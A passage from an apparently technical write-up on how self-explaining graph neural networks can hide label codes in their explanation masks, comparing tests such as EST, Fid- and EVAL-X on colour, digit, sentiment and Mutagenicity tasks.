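In the run that Azzolin and colleagues plotted for the colour task, GSAT highlighted roughly one red node for one class and one blue node for the other, and did not use the green and violet nodes. Red and blue are relevant, but a single red node doesn't show that red nodes outnumber blue ones. In that run, EST rejected 59% of the masks, Fid− rejected 1%, and robust Fid− rejected none.

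The other two models came closer to the invented code. In one run, DIR highlighted the violet node for one class and a single blue node for the other. In an SMGNN run, the mask contained the green and violet nodes for one class and was empty for the other, so the empty mask probably served as a signal.

On the digits, training can lead a model to highlight either the digit or the background. GSAT highlighted the whole digit plus some background, and EST rejected hardly any of its masks, whereas SMGNN highlighted background patches and had nearly all of its masks rejected. SMGNN's average ROC-AUC of 0.432 is slightly below chance, with a large spread between seeds (0.185).

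On the sentiment data, SMGNN highlighted emotional words, and few of its masks failed. DIR highlighted the comma and full stop for one class and often picked words with little meaning for the other. The Mutagenicity masks tended to highlight single carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen atoms, which indicate little about mutagenicity on their own. These masks are harder to judge because nobody knows exactly which atoms the models need.

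The rates don't estimate how common degenerate masks are in practice, because the settings were chosen to favour small masks. Rejection also doesn't prove that a model uses a code. On the colour task, GSAT's background rate was 0.3, so the classifier could still receive the other red and blue nodes at about 30% strength and count them itself. The mask would then be incomplete, but the extractor wouldn't be passing on the answer. Changing the mask by hand while keeping the graph fixed could distinguish these cases. If moving the high score from green to violet changes the prediction, the classifier is reading a code.

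### False alarms and masks that cover everything

EST can reject a correct mask because the altered graphs are unlike anything in the training data. The model described earlier relies on the house but fails on graphs with fewer than 15 edges. In the 20-edge example, EST keeps the six house edges, but a tree edge remains only if neither the edge nor either of its end nodes is removed, which has probability 1/8. A typical sample therefore has about eight edges, so the model fails and EST rejects the mask.

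Taking the maximum makes this worse. If an irrelevant change had a 2% chance of altering the prediction, 50 independent samples would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading mask than to reject a good one. That is reasonable for an audit, but a high rejection rate should lead to further tests before anyone concludes that the masks are degenerate.

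The test also can't detect irrelevant material inside a mask. GSAT's scores on the sentiment data were all close to 1, so its masks covered entire graphs and left nothing to remove. EST rejected none of them, but the 0% in the table isn't evidence that those explanations are good. A mask that contains the house and half the tree could also pass, which is a problem for models whose masks include redundant edges.

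Reporting the size of the mask or comparing it with random masks of the same size would expose the extreme cases. Christiansen and colleagues tested ProtGNN, an interpretable model that compares graphs with learned examples, on Mutag. Its predictions hardly changed when it received only the part it had highlighted, but random parts of the same size gave the same perfect score. They also tested PIGNN+P, a related model, on graphs with a house or a ring. It classified all of them correctly, but removing the highlighted part affected whether the prediction was right in only 1% of graphs, compared with 50% for a random part of the same size.

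### Preventing the code

One remedy is to check whether the rest of the input still predicts the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor that receives only the unselected words, and trains the selector to make that predictor fail. On the colour task, this would penalize a mask on the violet node, because the red and blue nodes outside it still predict the label. But on Spurious-Motif, where the base also helps to predict the training label, the same penalty would encourage the extractor to include the base in its mask.

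Jethani and colleagues instead evaluate masks with a predictor trained on randomly chosen features (EVAL-X). Random selections carry no code for the label, so the predictor has to learn from the visible features themselves. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this method is hard to apply to counting tasks, because removing random nodes can change the correct label. *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli et al., 2024) also proves that EVAL-X and two other scores don't reliably rank explanations without a code above those with one, and proposes a score called STRIPE-X that does.

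### What this means for matching the true subgraph

SMGNN's ROC-AUC below 0.5 on the digits could mean that the model relies on the background, or that the extractor identified the digit and used background patches to signal it. A poor match with the true subgraph is therefore weak evidence that an interpretable model uses the wrong part of the graph. Swapping motifs and bases, as described earlier, is a more direct test.

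A mask that matches the motif well can also be misleading. People can deliberately build models that produce plausible masks while relying on other features. Even a mask that ranks every motif edge above all other edges can carry extra information in its scores. For example, an extractor could give all the house edges 0.99 when the base is a ladder and 0.90 when it is a tree. ROC-AUC would be 1 in both cases, but the classifier could infer the type of base from the scores.

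A simple check for codes, which needs no annotated edges, is to count how often each pattern that the masks highlight occurs in the graphs of each class, including graphs where the extractor didn't highlight it. The violet node occurs in every graph of both classes, so its presence can't explain the label. A planted house would pass the check because it occurs mainly in one class. A ladder that usually comes with houses would also pass, because the check doesn't detect shortcuts.
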